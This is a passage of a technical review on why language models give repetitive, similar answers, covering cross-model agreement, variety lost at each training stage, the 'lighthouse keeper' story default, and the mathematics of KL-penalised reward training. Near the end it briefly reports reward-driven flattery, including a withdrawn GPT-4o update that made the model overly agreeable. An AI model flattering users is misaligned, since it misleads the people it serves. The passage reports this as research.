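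| Alibaba | Qwen 2.5 72B: 1.98 | Qwen 3 235B: 1.25 | Qwen 3.8 2.4T: 1.20 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku: 2.29 | Claude Opus 4.5: 1.00 | Claude Sonnet 5.5: 1.98 |
| DeepSeek | V3-0324: 1.61 | V3.2: 3.23 | V4 Pro: 1.81 |

Models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Alibaba became more conventional. Anthropic's did too, until some of its fifth-generation models reversed the trend, although Claude Opus 5.5, at 1.35, stayed near the bottom. DeepSeek's models show no consistent trend. The table also mixes large and small models. When Parikh compared only models of a similar class within each developer's range, the overall decline was too weak to distinguish from chance.

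The favourites can be stable over shorter periods. Parikh repeated 31 of the prompts on 41 models about three months after the first round, and the most common answer changed in only two categories. Diamond replaced sapphire as the favourite gemstone, and butterfly replaced ant as the favourite insect.

### Possible causes of the agreement

Developers train their models on much of the same web text, which could give the models similar preferences. They also use other models' outputs as training examples, which could pass common answers from one model to another. Developers who hire similar raters or use similar reward models may also reward the same kind of answer. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* describes the agreement as "a structural consequence" of how developers build models. That may be right, but the agreement alone cannot show which part of the process causes it. Jiang and colleagues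 acknowledge that their study did not establish a cause.

A small shared preference can produce near-total agreement if each model also becomes more repetitive. Suppose two models learn from their training text that "oak" is the most likely answer, with a probability of 31%. If they sample at that probability, both will output "oak" about 10% of the time (0.31²). If post-training then makes each model always give its most probable answer, they will agree every time, even though neither has copied the other and their underlying preferences have not become more alike.

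The best evidence that shared web text leads models to the same answers comes from base models. Parikh found that several of them already ranked the census's top answer first among the leading candidates in 56 to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. This test is imperfect because the web now contains a great deal of AI writing, and a base model trained on recent pages may have picked up "serendipity" from older chatbots as well as from people.

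Direct copying can make models more alike, as it did with the two base models that Sun and colleagues trained on the same ChatGPT conversations. The census contains a possible example of how a single word spreads. Parikh searched the 2.15 million examples that the developers of Olmo used for supervised fine-tuning and found "serendipity" in 395 of them. Some came from AI-written demonstrations of a tool that returns random words, most often "serendipity". Olmo began to choose the word only at this stage, which is consistent with copying, but Parikh did not test whether removing these examples would remove the habit.

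An experiment by Fortier and colleagues suggests that a model copies an answer from its training data most readily when it already tends to give that answer. They fine-tuned a small Llama base model on about a thousand examples, including one that compared time to a sandwich. When they then asked for metaphors about time, the model didn't use the sandwich, and 48% of its answers compared time to a river. The model needed five to seven copies of the sandwich example to learn that comparison, while a single river example was enough to reinforce the river. In ordinary training, examples taken from other models may therefore strengthen preferences that came from the web. But real training sets are far larger and can repeat the same answer hundreds of times, so they could also introduce new preferences.

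*Expressing Social Emotions* found that OpenAI's GPT was the model most strongly correlated with every other model, and suggests that its large and varied training data may be the reason. Other developers' use of ChatGPT's outputs could also explain the pattern.

There is less evidence about the effect of similar raters. Reward models that undervalue equally good alternatives could push different developers' models in the same direction, but much of the agreement appears before preference tuning begins. Post-training as a whole can still change how conventional a model's answers are. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model, but V3.2 had twice the average surprisal. V3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, compared with 7 for V3.2. Most of that difference came from wider sampling. It cannot be attributed to raters alone because DeepSeek changed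 several parts of the training between the two versions.

Controlled experiments could separate these causes. Researchers could train base models only on text from before ChatGPT's release and compare their favourite answers with those of current models. Parikh proposes training one base model twice, with and without the AI-written examples that contain the models' favourite word. To test the influence of raters, a developer could change only the people who judge answers for preference tuning and keep the base model and fine-tuning examples the same.

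Parikh also proposes repeating the census in many languages. If the models' favourites come from English web text, the favourites should differ in languages where people write about other trees and foods. If translations of the same favourites appear in every language, the models are probably carrying preferences from one language to another. The character-name study offers some support for this second possibility, because some names recurred in all four of its languages.

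## Where variety is lost during training

To find which training stage narrowed an assistant's answers, researchers need to test the model at earlier stages too. Some developers of open models publish a copy after each stage, so researchers can send the same requests to every copy and see where the answers become more alike. Most of this work uses two model families from the Allen Institute for AI, Olmo and Tülu. The studies all find that variety falls between the base model and the assistant, but they reach different conclusions about which stage is responsible.

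### Three lines from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, using 13 versions of Olmo 3 at its smaller size of 7 billion parameters. Three lines of models start from the same base model:

- Think models reason in writing before they answer. Their SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million worked answers from just two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. (A teacher model is one whose outputs serve as training examples for another.) Preference tuning and reinforcement learning followed.
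- Instruct models answer directly. They went through the same three stages, but their 2.2 million SFT examples came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models, and contained no written reasoning.
- RL-Zero models skipped SFT and preference tuning. The developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with a different reward for each version, such as one for mathematics and one for code.

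The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks, from news summaries and programming to stories and contested moral questions. They measured only the final answers, without the written reasoning, using EAD for wording, embedding distance for meaning, contradiction scores for logic, and the Vendi score. The table shows how the average embedding distance changed at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's level.

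| Line | SFT | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Although their training differed, Think and Instruct ended with nearly the same average Vendi score, about 1.8, down from about 3.4 for the base model. Their outputs became less varied in meaning but not in wording, since EAD stayed level or rose.

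The Instruct line started its SFT from the Think model, which had already lost 62% of the base model's variety through SFT on examples from two teachers. After further SFT on examples from many sources, the net loss was 38%, so the broader examples restored 24 percentage points. This is decent evidence that broad data can widen a model that has become too narrow. It doesn't show how much variety the same data would have removed from a fresh base model, which could be more or less than 38%. The two sets of examples also differed in format and subject matter, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers.

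How much variety preference tuning removes also depends on how much the earlier stages have left. Preference tuning removed 4 points from Think, which had little variety left, and 23 from Instruct, which had more. The preference data also differed somewhat between the two lines.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether written reasoning led the Think models to the same answers. They had the models skip it by inserting an empty reasoning block at the start of each reply. Accuracy fell by 8 to 32% on all six tasks with checkable answers, but the final answers were hardly more varied on any task. Stories became slightly more varied. The narrowing is therefore in what the models learned, and users can't undo it by switching the reasoning off.

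The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the variety partly because they changed less overall. They solved 50 to 61% of school mathematics problems, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. An AI judge preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but rated RL-Zero's stories no better than the base model's. The result still shows that reinforcement learning does not have to remove much variety. Its effect depends on the reward. Versions rewarded for following instructions kept 99%, while versions rewarded for working code kept 88%. The effect also depends on the task and the starting model. On school mathematics, Instruct's final reinforcement learning stage removed variety equal to 37% of the base model's.

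### Fewer wrong answers, or fewer right ones

Some of this loss is welcome. The base model got 44% of its attempts at school mathematics wrong, and there are more ways to be wrong than right, so removing mistakes also removes variety. To see how much of the loss this explained, Karouzos and colleagues compared the loss across all answers with the loss among correct answers only. Among correct answers, most of the loss remained on a test of following instructions, 57 to 64% on mathematics, 38% on one programming test, and almost none on another.

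The correct answers were already quite similar before post-training. Their Vendi score was about 1.7 for the base model and 1.3 to 1.6 for the Think and Instruct models on most tasks. The drop is small, but it affects a common method of improving accuracy by sampling many answers and taking the most frequent one. On school mathematics, this method raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4.

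Think had little room to improve, so those two figures exaggerate the effect. A fairer comparison is between the RL-Zero model rewarded for mathematics and Think with its reasoning switched off, both of which got about 49% of algebra problems right. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think. On questions designed around popular misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate, because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

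Nobody can make this split for stories or contested moral questions, because these tasks have no list of correct answers. The losses are also hardest to justify here. Think lost 78% of the base model's variety on a set of value-laden conversations, and both Think and Instruct lost about 63% on stories. The stories were better, according to the AI judge, but removing errors can't explain why they were so alike.

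### Examples written by other models

If a teacher model names an oak in 95% of its answers, a student that imitates it perfectly will do the same. A thousand examples from one teacher mostly repeat its defaults, so they contain less disagreement than examples from a thousand people would.

Developers use teachers anyway because their examples can improve a smaller model's output. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, adapted small models from summarising Reddit posts to summarising news. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the highlights published with the articles, an AI judge preferred the model's summaries to those highlights 55% of the time. When they used a larger model's summaries as the examples instead, the figure was 83%, but the fine-tuned model's summaries also suffered mode collapse, meaning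 that they became much alike. The source of the examples often affected quality more than which of five tuning methods the researchers used.

A developer who looks only at quality scores would always choose the teacher. The loss of variety shows up only when someone samples several answers to the same request.

### The lighthouse keeper

One story has become a test case for tracing a default to its source. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) sent five simple requests, such as "Write a story", to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo reasoning model. Each model answered each request 1,000 times, producing 20,000 stories in total.

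The word "lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of the stories, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name Elias in 26.5%. In total, 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of eleven words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the word "lighthouse", and seven professions, including clockmaker, librarian and baker. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

Hamilton and Mimno then looked for these words in 2,700 recent novels and in Olmo 3's public training data. The table gives uses per million words.

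| Word | Novels | Web fiction (pre-training) | Stories in post-training data | The models' stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 2,428 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 1,221 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 3,005 |
| clockmaker | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 108 |

Elias is about 900 times as frequent in the models' stories as in the novels. The words are about as common in amateur Reddit stories as in the novels, so the models aren't imitating hobby writers either. The post-training stories account for part of the rise in names. Elias is about 20 times as common in them as in the novels, but 46 times as common again in the models' stories as in the post-training stories. The training data account for almost none of the rise in "lighthouse", which is only twice as common in the post-training stories as in the novels. These ratios are approximate because the last column pools four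 models, while the training columns describe only Olmo.

Of the 78,958 stories in Olmo's post-training data, only 3,053 contain any of the eleven words. That figure overstates the number of lighthouse stories, because the list includes ordinary words like "baker" and "mayor". The share of stories containing one of the words rises from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. The counts for the three stages add up to 3,010 rather than 3,053, but the difference is too small to affect the pattern. Most of the stories come from real users' conversations with ChatGPT, and only 2.6% of those contain one of the words, compared with 20.4% in one set of instruction-following exercises.

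These counts rule out the simplest explanation, that the model writes about lighthouses because most of the stories it was trained on did. The higher share in the later stages suggests that preference tuning is responsible, but Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answers, and preference tuning works on the difference between preferred and rejected ones. If Elias appears just as often in the rejected stories, the pairs would not train the model to favour him. Counting the rejected stories as well would be an easy way to check.

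Hamilton and Mimno suggest another cause, which they present as speculation and did not test. Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction about copyrighted characters, and some contain adult material, which Olmo rarely writes. Training may teach the model to avoid both, leaving the quiet tale of a lighthouse keeper as the safest option. This would explain why the models avoid certain stories, but not why they write about a lighthouse rather than an equally safe setting, such as a farm or a railway station. A direct test would be to retrain Olmo without the 3,053 stories. If it still wrote about Elias in the lighthouse, those stories could not be the main source.

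### The dispute over the decisive stage

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) attributes the narrowing to preference tuning. Liu asked three versions of a Mistral model 200 questions about common misconceptions, ten times each, and grouped the answers by how many pairs of adjacent letters they shared. All ten answers fell into one group for none of the questions with the base model, 1.5% with the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) version, and 4.0% with the preference-tuned version.

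Those percentages represent three questions and eight questions, so the case against preference tuning rests on a difference of five questions out of 200. The measure also counts only complete collapse. Liu's average number of groups among the ten answers is more informative. It fell from 9.28 to 8.63 after SFT and then to 8.01 after preference tuning, so the two stages reduced variety by about the same amount.

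Answer length also complicates the comparison. For the assistant version of Qwen3 14B, Liu found complete collapse on 32% of a smaller set of questions when answers stopped at 40 tokens, but on only 8% at 200 tokens. Longer answers have more room for differences in wording, whether or not their meaning differs.

Fortier and colleagues instead trace the similarity to the base model. They found that similarity was already high after SFT. Preference tuning then raised the average cosine by only about 0.03 for the two Olmo models, but by about 0.09 for the two Tülu models (from 0.71 to 0.80 for the smaller one). The Tülu increase is considerable because answers with different ideas already score about 0.7 in Schaeffer and colleagues' tests. Fortier and colleagues' comparison did not include the base models, so it can't show how much of the similarity SFT created.

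Fortier and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from their separate study of base models. When they gave the Llama 3.1 8B base model the opening "Here is a metaphor about time", its continuations were varied. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same words, 87% of the continuations compared time to a river. The model received no training between the two conditions. The added text only made it more likely that the next words would come from an assistant. Placing three well-known metaphors before the request had a similar effect, but with three less conventional ones, 27% of the continuations used the river comparison.

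A short round of SFT had the same effect as these prompts. The researchers fine-tuned the Llama model on general examples plus 30 metaphors, none about the test topics, to teach it the format. It still clearly favoured one metaphor for four of the five topics. They conclude that SFT reveals and strengthens existing preferences.

Post-training probably does more than reveal preferences the base model already had. With the assistant opening, the Olmo base model called time a thief in 85% of its answers. Yet the example answers that Fortier and colleagues print from Olmo after SFT and after each later stage all compare time to a river. The base model may well have had both preferences, but something in post-training determined which one users would see.

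Samanta and colleagues describe this as selection followed by settling. In the random-number tests described earlier, SFT reduced the base models' many patterns to one. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning then shifted more probability onto the peaks of that pattern. Across 15 tasks, such as rolling a die or picking a prime number, the probability on those peaks rose by about 43% over the base level for Olmo 2 and 28% for Tülu 3.

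To support the claim that SFT selects an existing pattern, the researchers compared a hundred base-model patterns with the result of SFT and kept the closest one. This is weak evidence, because a close match is not very surprising with a hundred candidates and only six sides on a die. However, patterns from one family's base model could also predict the other family's results after SFT, which is harder to explain by chance. The researchers could not identify the original pattern for colours and one-word metaphors, so the selection step is unproven for the open-ended requests that matter most to users.

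Parikh also found the largest change at SFT. In the one-word census, the larger Olmo model gave the most common answer 23% of the time as a base model, 54% after SFT, 58% after preference tuning and 57% at the end of training. Some of the jump at SFT comes from learning to answer at all, since a base model may simply continue the page. The ranking test described earlier avoids this problem, and it showed that SFT hardly changed the model's ranking but made its preference firmer. The base model and the SFT version both put the most common answer first in 68% of the categories, but that answer's share of the leading candidates' combined probability rose from 44% to 58%.

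All four studies tested the smaller Tülu 3 model, and the figures from three of them show how much the conclusion depends on the measure of variety.

| What the study measured | Base | After SFT | After preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity in meaning, open requests (Fortier) | not tested | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Differently worded groups in ten answers, factual questions (Liu) | 9.46 | 9.02 | not tested | 9.31 |
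| Share giving the most common word (Parikh) | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

The later stages made Tülu clearly more repetitive by the first measure but slightly more varied by the other two. All three results can be correct, because a model can express fewer ideas in its long answers while using just as many different phrasings and choosing single words a little more freely. Researchers who attribute a loss of variety to one stage should say which kind of variety they mean.

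The dispute is partly about what counts as a cause. If a base model could give many different patterns of answers and SFT fixes it on one of them, pre-training supplied the pattern and SFT removed the alternatives. SFT seems to remove more variety than any other single step for short answers, and for long ones when the examples come from few teachers. Preference tuning can still reduce variety substantially when SFT has left some, as happened in the Instruct line. To settle how much each stage contributes, researchers would have to train the same base model on several sets of SFT examples and then apply the same preference data to every version.

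### Training on AI-written text

Developers choose their teacher models, but AI-written text also gets into pre-training data through the web. Each generation of models could then learn from the last and lose a little more variety each time. Shumailov and colleagues studied this loop in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) and found that rare content disappears first.

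Suppose a model gives a certain answer 1% of the time, and the next model is trained on 100 of its answers. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that the rare answer is missing from the sample. If it is, the next model never learns it and can't pass it on. Common answers are much less likely to be lost this way, so mostly rare answers disappear as each model trains the next.

Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, set out the mathematics for a very simple kind of model, a normal distribution fitted to n samples. If each generation trains only on samples from the previous one, the variance eventually shrinks to zero. The outcome changes if each generation adds its samples to a growing collection that still includes the original data. Kazdan and colleagues had shown that the expected variance then levels off at a fixed share of the original:

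α = sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

α is about 0.99 with 200 samples per generation, so nearly all the variance survives, and about 0.84 with only 10. Accumulation is also closer to what happens on the web, where old human writing stays online as AI-written pages are added. The most alarming results therefore depend on discarding old data, which developers have no reason to do.

Qiao and colleagues found that the collapse can return if each generation keeps only the samples closest to some ideal before adding them to the collection. The variance then shrinks towards zero, quickly at first and then more and more slowly, even though the original data are still there. They focused mainly on hospitals and banks, which may have to judge artificial data against a small and unrepresentative set of their own records. But they note that the same mathematics applies to a program that generates several answers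 and keeps the one people would prefer.

Post-training data often go through such a filter, so the theorem is relevant to language models. But it assumes normal distributions and a single fixed ideal, whereas developers draw on many sources and ask for many kinds of answer. The theorem shows that keeping human data doesn't fully prevent a loss of variety if the selection is narrow, but it can't be used to predict how fast a real language model would lose variety.

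The frequency of the name Elara gives a rough estimate of how much of the web fiction used to pre-train Olmo 3 was written by AI. The name is almost absent from novels but appears 1,221 times per million words in the stories that Hamilton and Mimno generated with four models, compared with 1.2 in Olmo 3's web fiction. If AI-written stories on the web used the name as often as the four models do, they would make up only about a thousandth of that fiction. The true share could be higher, since earlier models may have used the name less. Newer collections will also contain more AI text, given that Pew Research Center's detector flagged 10% of a random sample of web pages from July 2026.

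For current models, the evidence of harm from AI-written text is therefore much stronger in post-training, where a single round of imitation can cause it. Even there, the results vary. DeepSeek trained V3-0324 partly on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. V3.2, or an earlier model it was built on, was also trained on AI-written reasoning, but V3.2 repeated itself far less than V3-0324 in Parikh's census.

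## Why rewarding preferred answers narrows the output

Reward-based training raises the probability of answers that score well. If several answers are equally good, it could in principle teach a model to give all of them, but it often leaves the model with just one, in large part because of the objective that the training maximises. This explanation applies only to preference tuning and reinforcement learning, not to the variety that a model loses earlier, in supervised fine-tuning.

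### The training objective

Reward-based training has two aims. One is a high average reward, and the other is to keep the model close to the reference model, an earlier version of itself. Developers include the second aim because a reward model only approximates human judgement, and training on its scores alone can produce text that scores well and reads badly. Training therefore looks for the model that maximises

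J(π) = E[R(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is a complete answer and R(y) is its reward. π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives this answer, and π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for it. E[R(y)] is the average reward over the model's answers, and β is the strength of the penalty. The KL penalty is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

It is 0 when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they drift apart. Exactly one distribution achieves the highest possible J:

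π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the objective gives J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so J is highest there. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same optimum.

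Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this formula as an update of beliefs in which the reference model supplies the prior probability of each answer and the reward supplies evidence about which answers are good. They also show that without the KL penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the answer with the highest reward, and they credit the penalty with avoiding this collapse.

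### Small differences in reward

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, used the same formula to reach a less reassuring conclusion. They compared the probabilities of two answers at the optimum. Z cancels out, which leaves

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = ( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ) · exp( (R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β )

If the reference model gives both answers the same probability, only the difference in reward makes one more likely than the other after training, and the ratio of their probabilities grows exponentially with that difference. The table shows the result for a difference of 0.1.

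| β | How many times likelier the higher-scoring answer is | Its share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | 99.995% |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ (e¹⁰⁰) | practically 100% |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common setting for β. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the usual range at 0.01 to 0.1. These values are hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. A reward model will almost never give two different stories the same score, and at low β even a meaningless difference in score can determine which one the model writes.

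Some training methods also magnify small differences in reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular form of reinforcement learning, has the model write several answers to each prompt. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 0.71 and four score 0.70, the results are +1 and −1, the same as if four answers were right and four were wrong.

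Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, tested how much the division matters by removing it. Before their training, a small Llama assistant gave 5.28 meaningfully different answers in ten on NoveltyBench. Ordinary GRPO reduced this to 2.08, and GRPO without the division reduced it to 2.28. The division therefore wasn't the main cause of the narrowing, though removing it also improved the quality of the answers.

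### Equally good answers

When a program checks the answers, correct ones usually get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0. Any two correct answers then have the same reward, so the formula keeps their probabilities in the same ratio as in the reference model.

Suppose the reference model solves a problem by a common method 30% of the time and by a rare method 2% of the time, and fails the other 68%. With a very weak penalty, failures almost disappear, and the two methods rise to about 94% and 6% of answers. The rare method's share has roughly tripled, but the common method is still 15 times as likely, and changing β does not change that ratio.

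Actual training can narrow the output more than this optimum would. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to pick 1 or 2 at random, and gave full reward for either number in the right format. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the model had favoured from the start. The optimum would have kept the original ratio, so something else must have caused the narrowing.

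Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on how the model learns along the way. Their theorem covers an idealised run that maximises reward without a KL penalty. It describes how the ratio between the probabilities of outcomes i and j changes over time:

d/dt ln( pᵢ / pⱼ ) = pᵢ · aᵢ − pⱼ · aⱼ

Here p is an outcome's current probability and a is the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 60% and 20%, and wrong answers make up the rest. The average reward is 0.8, so both correct answers are 0.2 above it. The common one gets a push of 0.12 and the rare one gets 0.04, because the common one appears in three times as many samples. This increases the common answer's lead even though it is no better than the rare one.

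The push toward correct answers weakens as wrong answers disappear, because a correct answer's reward is then barely above average. Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable, but that conclusion applies to their idealised training run. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy still keeps equally good answers in the same ratio as the reference model, though a weak penalty may not restore that ratio before training ends.

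One experiment used a grid with two destinations that earned the same reward. The model could reach one by 35 routes and the other by 7. When trained with ordinary GRPO, it found both early in training but ended up almost always going to the one with more routes. Something similar could happen in language, where an idea that a model can phrase in many ways has more chances to earn a reward than one with few natural phrasings.

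### Possible but negligible

Korbak and Perez write that the KL penalty avoids collapse, while GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the same objective is designed to produce it. The two claims are compatible because they define collapse differently. Korbak and Perez call a model collapsed if it can give only one answer. The optimum avoids this because it multiplies each reference probability by a positive number, so any answer the reference model could give remains possible. GX-Chen and colleagues consider a model collapsed unless every answer with a high reward also has a high probability.

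An answer can easily meet the weaker condition and fail the stronger one. In the last row of the table, the lower-scoring answer has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Even if eight billion people had each asked the model once a second since the Big Bang, any of them would have been extremely unlikely to see that answer. In Korbak and Perez's terms, setting β this low means treating a difference of 0.1 in the reward as overwhelming evidence.

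Researchers still use these penalties as a safeguard. For example, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) adds both a KL penalty and a bonus for randomness to training, partly to avoid mode collapse. Whether this works depends on how strong the two terms are relative to the rewards.

A stronger penalty is not a simple remedy. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example in which one answer has a reward of 0.75 and another has a reward of 1.0, but the reference model is nearly seven times as likely to give the first. The two are equally likely at the optimum when β, the strength of the penalty, is about 0.13. A higher β favors the more common answer, and a lower one favors the answer with the higher reward. A request with hundreds of good answers would need a different β to balance almost every pair.

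A high β also keeps more of the reference model's bad answers. In Kirk and colleagues' early summarization experiments, a stronger penalty lowered both quality and variety, so real training does not always follow the formula.

Other researchers have tried swapping the two models in the penalty, from KL(π ‖ π_ref) to KL(π_ref ‖ π). *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which the swapped version gave the most variety but lower accuracy. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the swapped penalty has a different optimum, in which probabilities no longer grow exponentially with the reward. But the probabilities of equally good answers still have the same ratio as in the reference model, so a rare good answer stays just as rare relative to a common one.

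### A preference for familiar text

If raters prefer familiar text, even a perfectly accurate model of their judgements will reward it. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this preference typicality bias and cites psychology research suggesting that people like what they have seen before and tend to find text more truthful when it is easy to process.

They describe the reward as the sum of an answer's true quality r(y) and a bonus for being typical:

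R(y) = r(y) + α · ln π_ref(y)

The reference model's probability serves as the measure of typicality, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the probabilities still need to be scaled to add up to 1. If there is no bias, γ is 1 and the formula is the same as before. Any positive bias makes γ greater than 1, and raising the reference probabilities to that power widens the gaps between them.

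Suppose the reference model gives three equally good jokes probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If γ is 2, their squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which become about 66%, 24% and 11% when scaled to sum to 100%. If γ is 5, the first joke gets 92%, and if γ is 10, it gets over 99%. Training magnifies the raters' slight preference for familiar answers, so the first joke comes to dominate even though the raters didn't judge it funnier.

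Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias with HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers, matching the answers in each pair on prompt and correctness rating, and measured each answer's probability under two large base models. The more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 (both ±0.07), so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

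Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. One may be clearer, better organised or free of grammatical mistakes, which would probably make it both more likely under a base model and more helpful to a reader. Some of the measured bias may therefore be a sound preference for better answers.

The estimates also can't go directly into the formula for γ, because it uses the log-probability of a whole answer and Zhang and colleagues used the average per token. In a 200-token answer, the total is 200 times the average, so an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to about 0.003 for the whole answer. With β at 0.1, γ would be about 1.03. Using 0.57 without this conversion would give a γ of 6.7, which is far too high. Even 1.03 is only an illustration, since helpfulness ratings and training rewards may use different scales.

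The test is good evidence that the bias exists, but it does not show how much of a model's repetitiveness comes from it. Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias a fundamental cause of mode collapse, but it can't be the whole cause, because much of the variety often disappears before preference tuning begins. More data will not remove the bias. Skobelev and colleagues point out that even a perfectly estimated reward preserves it, because it is in the judgements themselves. Zhang and colleagues' remedy, covered in the next section, is a prompt that asks for several answers with their probabilities.

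### From a slight taste to a constant habit

Slocum and colleagues worked out what the objective does when raters disagree. They assume the usual kind of reward model, which turns the share of raters who prefer each answer into a difference in reward. If the reference model finds two answers equally likely and a share p of raters prefer the first, the optimal model gives the first answer with probability proportional to p^(1/β) and the second with probability proportional to (1 − p)^(1/β). The table shows how often the model would then give the more popular answer.

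| Raters who prefer it | Model's use of it at β = 0.1 | Model's use of it at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.99% |

This may help explain the overused words described earlier. Slocum and colleagues give the example of two synonyms. People may hardly care which one a writer uses, but a model at the optimum will use the slightly more popular one nearly every time. If preferences were split exactly evenly, the model would keep the reference model's habits, but the collected ratings could still favor one word by chance. When raters with no real preference compare two words a hundred times, there is more than a one-in-three chance that one of the words will win at least 55 comparisons.

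The same arithmetic applies to style. If raters or reward models slightly favour long answers, lists, a confident tone or compliments to the user, the model can learn to include them in almost every reply. The evidence is clearest for length. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare their small Llama model's answers with a rival's. Ordinary reward-based training raised the model's win rate from 32.6% to 57.0%, but only from 31.9% to 48.7% after correcting for answer length. Nearly a third of the apparent improvement therefore came from the judge's preference for longer answers. Their second test corrects for both length and formatting, such as headings and lists, which suggests that formatting can also sway a judge.

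Reward models can also fail to penalise answers that exceed a length limit set by the user. Lanchantin and colleagues asked for exactly five words that could appear in a story with a given title. Their reward model did not penalise answers of the wrong length, so they had to set the scores for those answers to zero.

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, training with a reward for both quality and variety made a model's recommendations more varied but the style of its replies more alike. A user asked for a single shop for leather wallets and said there was no need for the whole thought process. The original Llama 3.3 70B replied "Amazon" all four times. After the training, it named three different shops in four replies, but each reply was longer and included a confident sales pitch. One praised the shop's slim designs, card slots and three-year warranty.

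In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model overly flattering and agreeable. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed.

A model is sometimes right to follow the majority. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the preference data they used, and that much of this was probably random error. If 80% of raters choose the correct answer and 20% misread the question, a model should not reproduce the wrong answers. But the objective also suppresses real differences in taste, because it does not distinguish them from such mistakes.

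### Separating variety from closeness

If the objective is part of the problem, researchers can change it. Slocum and colleagues start from the fact that the KL penalty combines two quantities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

The entropy H(π) measures how spread out the model's answers are. The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) measures how unlikely those answers are under the reference model. In the usual objective, β sets the weight of both, so developers cannot ask for more spread without also tying the model more closely to the reference. Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy a weight of its own, written here as η:

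J(π) = E[R(y)] + η · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

In the 80/20 example, raising η from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the majority answer's share from 99.9999% to 94%. At η = 1, the model matches the raters' 80/20 split.

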